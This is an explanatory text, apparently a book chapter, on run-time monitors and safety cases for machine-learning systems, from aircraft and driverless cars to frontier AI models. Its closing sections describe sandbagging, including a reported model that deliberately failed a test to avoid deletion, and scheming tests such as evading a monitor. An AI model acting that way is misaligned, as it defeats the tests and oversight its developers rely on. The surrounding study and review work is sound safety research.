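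Designers set an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside it. Crossing the threshold activates the backup, which F3269 calls the recovery function. If the backup cannot keep the aircraft within the outer limit, the whole arrangement has failed. Designers therefore have to measure every delay from sensor to completed recovery. They also have to calculate the system's coverage:

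coverage = states where a monitor can detect misbehaviour ∩ states from which a backup can recover

The symbol ∩ means that both conditions must hold. If a monitor works in all weather but engineers have verified its backup only on dry runways, the combined system covers only dry runways. F3269 forbids using the system outside its coverage.

The monitor, switch and backup must meet the level of assurance that the hazard calls for, but they are much smaller than the network. ASTM warns designers not to substitute run-time assurance for good design of the complex function. The 2021 edition does allow designers to upgrade that function after initial certification, with the aim of keeping later changes to the approval small. But when ASTM wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

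The standard's main example is the automatic ground collision avoidance system already in service on US Air Force F-16 fighters, where the unassured component is the pilot. The system lets the pilot fly until impact is imminent, performs a recovery manoeuvre and then returns control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the system pulled it out of the dive. The system needed data on the aircraft's motion and the height of the ground, but did not have to identify why the pilot had stopped flying.

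### A taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace and its partners applied the same idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft on the ground. As Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, explains, a network estimates the position of the runway's centreline from camera pictures. Three monitors make their own estimates of how far the aircraft has strayed:

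- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocity over time. It is usually the most accurate.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS fails or becomes less accurate, and it also corrects the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured acceleration. It is the last resort, because its errors grow with time.

A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence. Another component then compares the aircraft's current position, and where it would stop, with the safe limits and orders normal speed, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some unnecessary stops. The team generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

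To test the design, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning pictures and ran at four in the afternoon, while another was trained only on afternoon pictures and ran at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases to keep the aircraft safe. These runs show that the design can contain a serious, unrepaired training fault, but they are too few to show how often it would fail.

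*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the team's later demonstration of collision avoidance, which used a test aircraft and a second aircraft playing the intruder. A neural network and a conventional backup each proposed an avoidance route, and the assurance software predicted where both would lead before choosing one. The trials again included an intentionally defective network. A separate mathematical analysis found that a Boeing avoidance network did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which is the sort of fault a backup is meant to cover.

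Other teams are working towards military use. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports drone tests of neural controllers intended for spacecraft. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out an argument for certifying a monitored neural controller under US military airworthiness criteria, which are difficult or impossible for a neural controller to meet without a monitor.

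### Monitors that watch the network

The monitors on the taxiing aircraft check a physical quantity, its distance from the centreline. Developers who have no such quantity to check can monitor the network itself. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three types of monitor on a small network that finds runways in pictures taken during landing:

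- An operating-conditions monitor used the aircraft's position and angle to check that it was on a normal approach.
- An out-of-distribution monitor measured each picture's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejected pictures with values that were rare in the training data.
- An internal monitor recorded the values in one of the network's last layers when its detections were correct, then rejected detections that produced values outside those ranges.

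The test used 2,212 computer-generated pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of them, by a strict measure of how closely it outlined the runway. The percentages below are derived from the published results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
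| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected so many correct outputs that the network was only slightly more reliable on the accepted pictures than on the full set. The out-of-distribution monitor was barely better than rejecting a fifth of the pictures at random.

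The monitor performed much better on damaged pictures, partly by rejecting nearly everything. In heavy artificial fog, it caught 96 percent of the errors but also rejected 94 percent of the correct outputs. This may be acceptable for an aircraft that can abandon the landing, but the network then provides almost no help in fog. With medium frosted blur, however, the monitor missed 84 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so better ones should improve on these figures. Even so, they conclude that monitored systems are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

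Monitors of the network's internal values also lose one of the main advantages of Simplex. Retraining the network changes the internal values that the same picture produces, so developers have to refit and retest the monitor, whereas a GPS check on the aircraft's position stays the same.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs unlike the training data, on the assumption that these are the ones the network gets wrong. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this assumption by simulating a perfect detector. They knew which test images came from outside the training distribution, so they could reject all of those and accept the rest.

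The experiments paired 27 sets of unusual pictures with two network designs, for 54 combinations. Each set contained objects the network had never learned, blurred or brightened pictures, or adversarial examples. The perfect detector did best on unfamiliar objects, but even there it missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in over half of the combinations. It missed a larger share in the other two groups. The missed errors were on ordinary pictures, which the detector accepts by definition.

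In one example, a network classified 93.7 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 80.4 percent after the researchers doubled their brightness. Given 100 pictures of each kind, a perfect detector of brightened pictures would reject all 100 brightened ones, including about 80 that the network had classified correctly. It would catch about 20 errors but miss about 6 on ordinary pictures, nearly a quarter of all the errors.

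Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by how many of the network's errors it catches, wherever the inputs come from. When they compared six real monitors this way, the ranking changed. They also found that excluding pictures the network had got wrong in training raised the share of errors one monitor caught from 75 to 77 percent.

Uncertainty estimates are meant to predict errors more directly. For example, developers can run the same picture through a network many times with different neurons randomly switched off, and treat large differences between the answers as a warning. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Forsberg, Lindén et al., 2020) discusses a comparison in which several such methods did better than the network's ordinary confidence score. No method was best overall, and the more cautious ones also rejected more correct answers. The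 most dangerous errors are confident ones, and a threshold on uncertainty won't catch a network that gives the same wrong answer every time.

In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) accept that run-time monitors measure substitutes for correctness, and want developers to test the monitors before relying on them. They also recommend keeping logs after release to find failures the monitors missed. When a monitor does activate, it can show developers a failure worth repairing before anyone is hurt.

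### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose a network fails dangerously r times per hour. A share b of those failures comes with a condition that also disables the monitor, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest. The combined rate is

rate = r[b + (1 − b)m]

If r is 10⁻³, b is 0.01 and m is 10⁻⁴, then

rate = 10⁻³ × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 10⁻⁵ per hour

With no shared failures, the rate would be 10⁻⁷, a hundred times lower. The result depends almost entirely on b:

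| Share of failures that also disable the monitor (b) | Combined rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.001 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

If b is 0.01, making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures would improve the total by less than 1 percent. Engineers call the shared failures common-cause failures. For example, low sun might blind a camera that both parts use, or the developers of both might have forgotten wheelchair users.

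Even people who work separately tend to make related mistakes. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) found this in the 27 programs described earlier, although each program was extremely reliable by itself. Supporters of using several versions criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stressed that the experiment had tested one assumption, statistical independence. Several versions can still be safer than one, but engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates. The question is topical again because language models make extra versions cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions written by one model may well share more faults than versions written by 27 people.

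Simplex offers a partial answer because its monitor and backup do a different, easier job than the network. Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarises a 2001 paper in which Lui Sha, one of the designers of Simplex, found that a simple, reliable core matters more than differences between the parts. A few lines of code that compare a distance with a threshold probably won't contain the same fault as a pedestrian detector, but they can still receive the same wrong distance.

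Developers cannot easily measure b, the fraction of the network's failures that the monitor misses. By the exposure formula, showing that b is no more than 1 percent requires about 300 failures in real use, with the monitor catching every one. At one failure per thousand hours, that takes about 300,000 hours, as long as testing the whole system to show a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. Inserting faults deliberately, as Cofer's team did, produces many failures quickly, but only of the kinds that someone has thought of. A claim that b is low therefore needs an argument based on design features, such as separate sensors, power supplies and data.

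Patching can also raise b. Suppose developers repair half of the network's failures, and the monitor would have caught all the ones they repaired. Then r falls to 5 × 10⁻⁴, but b rises to 0.02, so the combined rate stays at 10⁻⁵ and the passengers are no safer.

ISO 26262 lets car makers split a safety requirement between redundant parts if the parts are sufficiently independent, which gives them a strong incentive to show that independence. They can divide a requirement at level D, the strictest, into two at level B, or assign all of level D to a monitor and leave the network with no safety level of its own. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the idea inside a single large network, with separate branches for the camera and for lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If one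 sensor fails, the other branch should keep the car's picture of the scene usable.

This could help with a broken sensor, but both branches feed one shared network, and a fault there would affect everything after it. The proposed system also uses the camera's calibration to line up the lidar data, so a calibration error could corrupt the combined data. Kirchner and colleagues leave verifying independence to future work.

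### False alarms and the lack of a safe state

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second produces 108,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly rejects one picture in a million would raise a false alarm about every nine hours of driving. If each alarm triggered hard braking, the monitor would create one of the hazards it was supposed to control. Waiting for five more pictures to confirm the problem would remove many brief errors but add 0.17 seconds to the delay. In the earlier example, the switching distance would grow from 41.5 to 46.1 metres, and the car would have to brake for more distant objects.

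ASTM tells designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth. A mild first response, such as telling the taxiing aircraft to slow down, makes false alarms easier to tolerate.

Some systems also have no safe fallback in some situations. A taxiing aircraft can stop, but one in flight needs a backup that can keep flying. A pilot can abandon a landing while there is enough fuel for another attempt, and can reject a take-off only while there is enough runway left to stop. A driverless car can stop in its lane, which may be reasonable on a quiet street but dangerous on a motorway. The fallback can itself cause harm, as when the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over. Asking a remote assistant works only if the car can wait safely for an answer. If a network misses a tumour on a scan, no physical limit is broken, and the only real backup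 is another reading of the scan.

### Relying on the same perception

If the monitor for the braking car gets its distances from the pedestrian detector, it has the same weakness as Fulton and Platzer's proof. When the detector misses a pedestrian, the switch receives no distance to that person and doesn't act, so b is 1 for this type of failure.

The taxiing aircraft avoided the problem because surveyors can record a runway's position in advance and GPS can then locate the aircraft relative to it, but no database contains the positions of pedestrians. Dario and colleagues observe that computer vision often has no straightforward alternative to a deep network. Cofer asked in 2020 whether engineers can always define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. Forsberg and colleagues thought that designing adequate monitors for a vision network in aviation would be extremely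 difficult, and advised using such networks only where they are most valuable.

A monitor with a separate radar offers a partial solution, since it can detect an obstacle without recognising it as a person. Its usefulness depends heavily on speed. A shuttle moving at 4 metres per second (14 kilometres an hour) could brake gently, at 3 metres per second squared, and still not have to start until an object was about 5 metres away. At that range a false alarm delays passengers by a few seconds, and the monitor protects a wheelchair user whom the network has missed, provided the radar detects her. At 30 metres per second, the monitor has to trigger any braking at 87 metres, where a bridge or a road sign can look like an obstacle and hard braking can cause a crash. The faster the car travels, the more information the monitor needs about what it has detected, and the harder it is to verify.

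## What does a safety case for a learned component look like?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The maker of a learned emergency brake might have test results, a few proofs about the network and a monitor that covers some of its failures. None of these shows by itself that the car is safe enough, so the safety case combines them. Safety cases are well established in aerospace, railways, defence and nuclear power. Some laws require them, as does UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles.

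### Claims, arguments and evidence

Every safety case contains the same basic parts, shown here for an emergency brake.

| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that is either true or false | The detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres |
| Evidence | Supports a claim | Results on 92,592 test pictures |
| Argument | Explains why the support is enough | The pictures cover every distance and walking speed in the requirements |
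| Context | Limits where the claim applies | Country roads in clear daylight |
| Assumption | Has to be true for the argument to work | Simulated pictures resemble those from the car's camera |
| Defeater | Gives a reason to doubt a claim, an argument or evidence | No test picture shows a wheelchair user |

Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, presents a safety case as a tree. The top claim, called a goal, is in a rectangle. A parallelogram can contain the strategy for dividing that goal into smaller ones, and each finished branch ends in a circle that names a piece of evidence. Context and assumptions are attached at the side.

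Claims-arguments-evidence, a notation from the London consultancy Adelard, has three main symbols and puts an argument between each claim and its support. Writers therefore have to explain every step, whereas in the York notation the strategy is optional. Both notations make a case easier to check, but a neat diagram can still connect sound evidence to a claim it doesn't support.

### The six stages of AMLAS

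*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from York. It has six stages, each with a template argument for developers to fill in. It is mainly for networks trained on labelled examples, not for language models.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. A radar finds an object on a collision course, and a network with about 7.5 million weights decides whether the camera picture shows a pedestrian. A second network rejects pictures that look unlike the training data. The team published the software, the pictures and the full safety case.

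The first stage of AMLAS sets the scope. The team designed SMIRK for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. They identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. A driver can often make up for the first by braking, but can do almost nothing about the second. The resulting safety requirement is that the car brake automatically if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian.

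In the second stage, developers turn this into requirements for the network, as Paterson and colleagues show for stop signs. Developers first decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs on those miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the car's stopping distance then determine how many pictures of each sign the network has to get right. In their example, the network must detect the sign in 95 percent of pictures taken within 80 metres.

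The SMIRK team took most of its limits from earlier research instead of deriving them from a tolerable accident rate, so it is hard to say how safe a 7 percent miss rate would be. The requirements also cover only upright people, not anyone sitting or lying on the road, which seems to exclude wheelchair users.

The third stage concerns data, which should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The SMIRK team simulated 4,928 scenes with eight different characters, varying their speed, direction and distance, and another 100 scenes with objects such as cubes and cones. They trained the network on only three of the characters, all adults, and kept three others for the final tests.

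In the fourth stage, the developers train the network, record their decisions and test it on a separate set of pictures. In the fifth, engineers who did not help develop the network test it on pictures the developers have never used.

In the sixth stage, deployment, developers install the network in the complete system, test it there, record its known errors and plan how to monitor it. The SMIRK team chose 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians from 2,430 possible combinations, so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. The car braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started no more than 20 metres away. The car also braked in 25 slightly altered versions. By the exposure formula, braking in all 50 encounters would support a failure rate below 6 percent, but only if the encounters were a random sample of real ones.

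### What SMIRK's results support

The independent test used 208,884 pictures. These are the main results, as percentages of the pictures or sequences tested:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 metres | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-picture sequences with two or more misses | 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

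The network alone produced too many false detections. The filter solved that problem but made misses about 18 times as common. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets all its requirements.

The last row has two limits because the safety case is inconsistent. The written requirement is that in 99 percent of five-picture sequences, the network misses the pedestrian no more than once. That allows two or more misses in 1 percent of sequences, but the team tested against a limit of 3 percent. SMIRK's rate was 2.3 percent, which meets the limit the team tested against but not the written one.

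The final test pictures show a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. According to the published counts, the filter added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. The filter was trained on pictures of adults in casual and business clothes, so his work clothes probably differed too much from those in the training pictures. With the filter on, SMIRK missed him in about 9 percent of his pictures taken within 50 metres, which is above the 7 percent limit. The average across all three characters stayed within the limit because SMIRK rarely missed the other two.

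The car braked for the construction worker in all four of the main simulated encounters that included him. But the filter never rechecks an object it has rejected, so one wrong rejection can last for the rest of the car's approach.

Outsiders can find these faults because the team published its requirements and counts along with its conclusion. But readers cannot resolve the remaining doubts from the counts. The simulated scenes contain very little beyond what the team deliberately put there, so they provide almost no evidence about which real objects SMIRK would mistake for a person.

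### Cars that follow spoken or written instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into driving actions. A passenger could therefore tell the car to reverse while someone is standing behind it, a hazard that SMIRK does not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) provides two template arguments, one that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one that it accepts suitable ones. A safety case needs both, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first.

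Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation, so Yu and colleagues divide these claims by what the car is doing, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking or reversing. They also extend the usual hazard analysis to include "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction.

Yu and colleagues used the templates to write part of a case for SimLingo, a model that drives in a simulator, but they do not report how often SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions. Dividing the claims by manoeuvre leaves out the many ways people can phrase a request. They plan to deal with ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions later. Even if the car understood language perfectly, it would have to detect a pedestrian before it could refuse to reverse into them.

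### When a failure reopens the case

UL 4600 connects a safety case to experience on the road through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. Koopman, who led the drafting of the standard, treats a crossed threshold as evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose developers claim that their brake misses at most one wheelchair user in every 1,000 encounters. They would expect no more than two misses in 2,000 encounters. If the cars' recordings show eight, the claim is almost certainly false, because a brake that only just met it would have eight or more misses in about one of every 900 sets of 2,000 encounters. The developers need a way to find misses that the network did not detect. For example, they could look for people whom it first detected at 15 metres although they had been in view at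 50.

One miss in those 2,000 encounters would be consistent with the claim, but it might still expose a gap in the argument. AMLAS links each requirement to data and tests, so developers can work out where to resume:

| What the investigation finds | Stage to reopen |
|---|---|
| Nobody had identified the hazard | 1. Scope |
| The requirement covers only upright people | 2. Requirements |
| The data include no wheelchair users at dusk | 3. Data |
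| The data were adequate, but the network did not learn from them | 4. Training |
| The car has a different camera from the one assumed | 6. Deployment |

They then have to review the later stages, and retraining always requires new tests. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage to every update.

They also describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer that had to go back to the first stage. Using it in practice showed that the system could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. Nobody had identified that hazard during design, so the team had to reconsider its hazard analysis.

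This makes a safety case a useful addition to incremental patching. A developer who only patches the network adds pictures of wheelchair users and tests it again, whereas one with a safety case also has to explain why the original argument failed. If the reason is that the requirement covers only upright people, it also leaves out children sitting on the kerb and cyclists who have fallen off. The developer can then prevent those failures, which patching alone would do only if the network happened to generalise that far. The benefit depends on somebody finding the real gap in the argument rather than just adding "wheelchair users" to a list.

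### Waymo's safety case

Waymo has published the method behind its safety case but not the case itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) gives the top claim as the absence of unreasonable risk. The case covers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software, its behaviour on the road and the running of the taxi service. Waymo writes its claims in tables, in ordinary language, and assesses the quality of the evidence and whether the argument makes sense as a whole.

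*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria that form the main branches. Several concern performance, such as the predicted number of collisions per million miles compared with human drivers. Others concern whether engineers have completed work such as the hazard analysis. A safety board approves the targets in advance and then decides whether to release the software. It can also limit how many miles the fleet drives, where it drives and how quickly the new version reaches all the cars.

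Waymo combines average results with judgements about individual events. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends a similar structure for automated vehicles in general, with one argument about overall risk and another about particular scenarios, including unknown ones.

One of the twelve criteria covers traffic rules and includes targets for how often the cars break certain rules per mile or per encounter. In principle, this criterion could have caught the fault that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses, but Waymo released the faulty software. The papers do not give the targets or the results, so outsiders can't tell whether there was no target for school buses, the tests missed the fault, or the board accepted the risk.

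In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme and its remote assistance. According to the trade magazine EVMagz, the auditors examined how Waymo develops and maintains the case, including its policies, management and practice. The audit is useful evidence that the company follows a careful process, but it does not establish that the top claim is true. Two months later, a remote assistant wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. There is also no agreed standard for judging the argument itself. Waymo (2025) says the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

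### Can a safety case mislead the people who write it?

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed the danger. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the risk and prevented the accident. The people who prepared the actual one had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so their work became largely a paperwork exercise. A self-driving car company with a long record of driving and fixing failures could easily make the same mistake.

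Leveson sees a more general problem in the purpose of a safety case. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She thinks engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. SMIRK illustrates her concern. SMIRK's developers looked for the group with the worst results and chose children, although the results for the construction worker were worse at close range. They then showed that the system met its limits for children.

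Independent review is the usual safeguard against bias. At Waymo, the people who write the safety case do not develop or run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. Favarò and colleagues accept Leveson's concern, and say they published their method partly to counter the belief that only favourable information goes into a safety case. But the Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, whom Haddon-Cave criticised for failing to do the job properly. Reviewers need enough time and access to check the evidence themselves, and the authority to withhold approval.

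*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes searching for doubts part of its method. Developers write down each doubt, called a defeater, and answer it with evidence, change the claim or record it as a residual doubt. The argument is strong enough when nobody can find another credible doubt that would change the decision. Language models could reduce the effort this search takes, and Yu and colleagues cite several attempts to use them for it.

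Assurance 2.0 also asks how well the evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One way to measure this is

weight of evidence = log (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

SMIRK's 208,884 test pictures add nothing to the case for the claim that it recognises wheelchair users. None of the pictures contains a wheelchair user, so the results would be the same whether the claim was true or false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and its logarithm is 0.

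Confidence in a whole safety case is much harder to calculate. Suppose the top claim depends on 34 others, and an assessor is 99 percent sure of each. If they are independent, the probability that all 34 are true is 0.99³⁴, or 71 percent. If one mistake would make them all false together, it is 99 percent. If no two of them can be false at once, it is 66 percent. Assessors rarely know how the doubts are related, and the 99 percent figures are also judgements. Favarò and colleagues say that the risks of a complex system cannot currently be totalled in a fully quantitative way, so Waymo's final decision is partly qualitative. A safety case of this kind is therefore difficult to compare with a target such as 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

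Koopman's heavy tail of rare situations also makes the context hard to describe, because a claim about city streets covers everything that might appear on them. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that open environments are particularly difficult to describe completely. Developers can narrow the context, as the SMIRK team did, but a car limited to empty country roads is not very useful.

They can also estimate how much they have left out. Waymo considers how often its engineers discover new scenarios with a high potential for injury, which resembles the earlier estimate based on failures seen only once. If engineers keep finding new scenarios, regulators have a reason to delay approval or limit the service before the undiscovered ones cause accidents.

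### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Leveson observed in 2011 that most papers on safety cases explained how to write one or gave opinions about them, without testing whether they worked. Testing them well would be difficult because serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases often changes its rules and management at the same time. The Nimrod accident shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent a disaster, but a single accident can't show how often good ones succeed.

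Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a system that detects wildfires, and SMIRK. These studies show that the method is practical in different fields, but none measures whether it reduces accidents. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating how well it works.

There is better evidence that the work can uncover mistakes. Engineers from the organisations behind SMIRK formally inspected its requirements and found that two were missing, one to recognise pedestrians of any size and one to recognise pedestrians of any appearance. The results for the construction worker suggest that SMIRK does not fully meet the appearance requirement.

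## Can a safety case be written for a general-purpose AI model?

The SMIRK team could state when their emergency brake should act, on which roads, and what might go wrong. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI model. The same language model may draft a contract and rewrite a bank's payment software, and its developers specified neither task. They have no operational design domain to describe and no finite list of hazards to work through.

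*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how general-purpose models complicate a safety case. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and a new prompt or tool can reveal more without any change to the weights. Many tasks have no agreed right answer, so developers often argue that the model is no worse than the people or software it replaces, which may never have been certified. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may find that the model has changed without notice, so the product is no longer the one it assessed.

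Lee and colleagues propose a safety case that changes with the system. A "builder" program would update the case after every round of design or testing. Regulators or accredited reviewers would check it with a "validator", and a registry would keep the approved versions so that auditors could compare them. This should make out-of-date evidence easier to spot, but it would not establish whether a test measures the right thing. Their case study is an AI system with a single use, evaluating tenders for a government, so its developers can work out whom it might treat unfairly. A safety case for an application like this can follow much the same steps as SMIRK's. It is harder to write one for the underlying model, because its developer releases it for almost any purpose.

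### Four kinds of argument

Developers who cannot list every hazard can start from the worst outcomes and argue that the model will not cause them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four ways to make this argument.

| Argument | Claim about the AI system | Rough equivalent for a car |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | It cannot cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | The vehicle is too slow and light to kill anyone |
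| Control | It cannot cause one, given the measures around it | A separate monitor brakes in time |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause great harm but behaves as it should | The network stops for everyone it should |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it safe | Another AI with a good record approves the network |

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) expected early cases to rely on inability, because the methods for showing it are relatively well established. The argument usually has this form:

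- Causing the harm requires ability A.
- A model with ability A would pass test T.
- The model fails test T.
- Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

The second step fails if the model performs below its real ability. This can happen because the testers give it poor tools or instructions, or because it underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

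The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has worked on safety cases since 2024, when Geoffrey Irving announced plans to sketch them for models more advanced than those of the time. Goemans and colleagues, some of them at AISI, then wrote a template for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. As Lee and colleagues point out, the template centres on tests of the model's abilities, because nobody can derive those abilities from a design document. AISI researchers also helped to sketch a control argument, in which testers try to get a model to steal data from a mock-up of a company's systems, and the developers have to show that their defences would work at least as well in real use.

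Buhl and colleagues warned that inability arguments would not last because models would eventually gain the dangerous abilities, and for some threats they already have. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic still argues that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For known weapons, the company relies on a control argument based on safeguards that block dangerous requests.

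Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines most of the four types. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities (inability), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely (trustworthiness), and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent a catastrophe if the first two claims were wrong (control). It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, a small step towards deference. This structure is reasonable because the case can still hold if one claim is false. But the claims are not independent if they all rest on tests of the same model.

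### DeepMind's case about scheming

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind wanted to show that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. With this inability argument, DeepMind did not have to prove that the model's aims are good, which is harder.

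DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need two abilities. One is stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, since ordinary oversight has been enough to stop all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

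Five tests measured stealth. In one, the model had to carry out a subversive act and hide the traces, and in another it had to word forbidden content so that a monitoring program would miss it. Eleven tests measured situational awareness, mostly by checking whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, which team member Robin Bloomfield co-authored, and followed Leveson's advice to try to show that the system was unsafe.

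Each member of the review team first read DeepMind's safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on a shared opinion. Two reviewers then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. The team also drew up its own model of the system, worked out how severe harm could occur, graded the evidence and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise took little part.

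### What the reviewers found

The most serious objection is to the claim that severe harm requires both stealth and awareness. Suppose an assessor is 80 percent sure that Gemini lacks the necessary stealth and 80 percent sure that it lacks the necessary awareness, and that the two judgments are independent. If harm requires both abilities, the probability that Gemini lacks at least one is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 percent. If either ability is enough, Gemini has to lack both, and the probability of that is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. The tests do not measure whether harm requires both, so the same results could support either level of confidence.

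Barrett and colleagues found little evidence for that premise. DeepMind's diagram cites "threat modelling and examples" for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the paper offers only a short comparison with human employees. The reviewers counter with two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

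The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for "severe harm". DeepMind had not defined the term, so the reviewers set the threshold at $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. But a model trying to cause an outage might need to get only one bad change past a tired code reviewer, which is much easier than deceiving the company for months.

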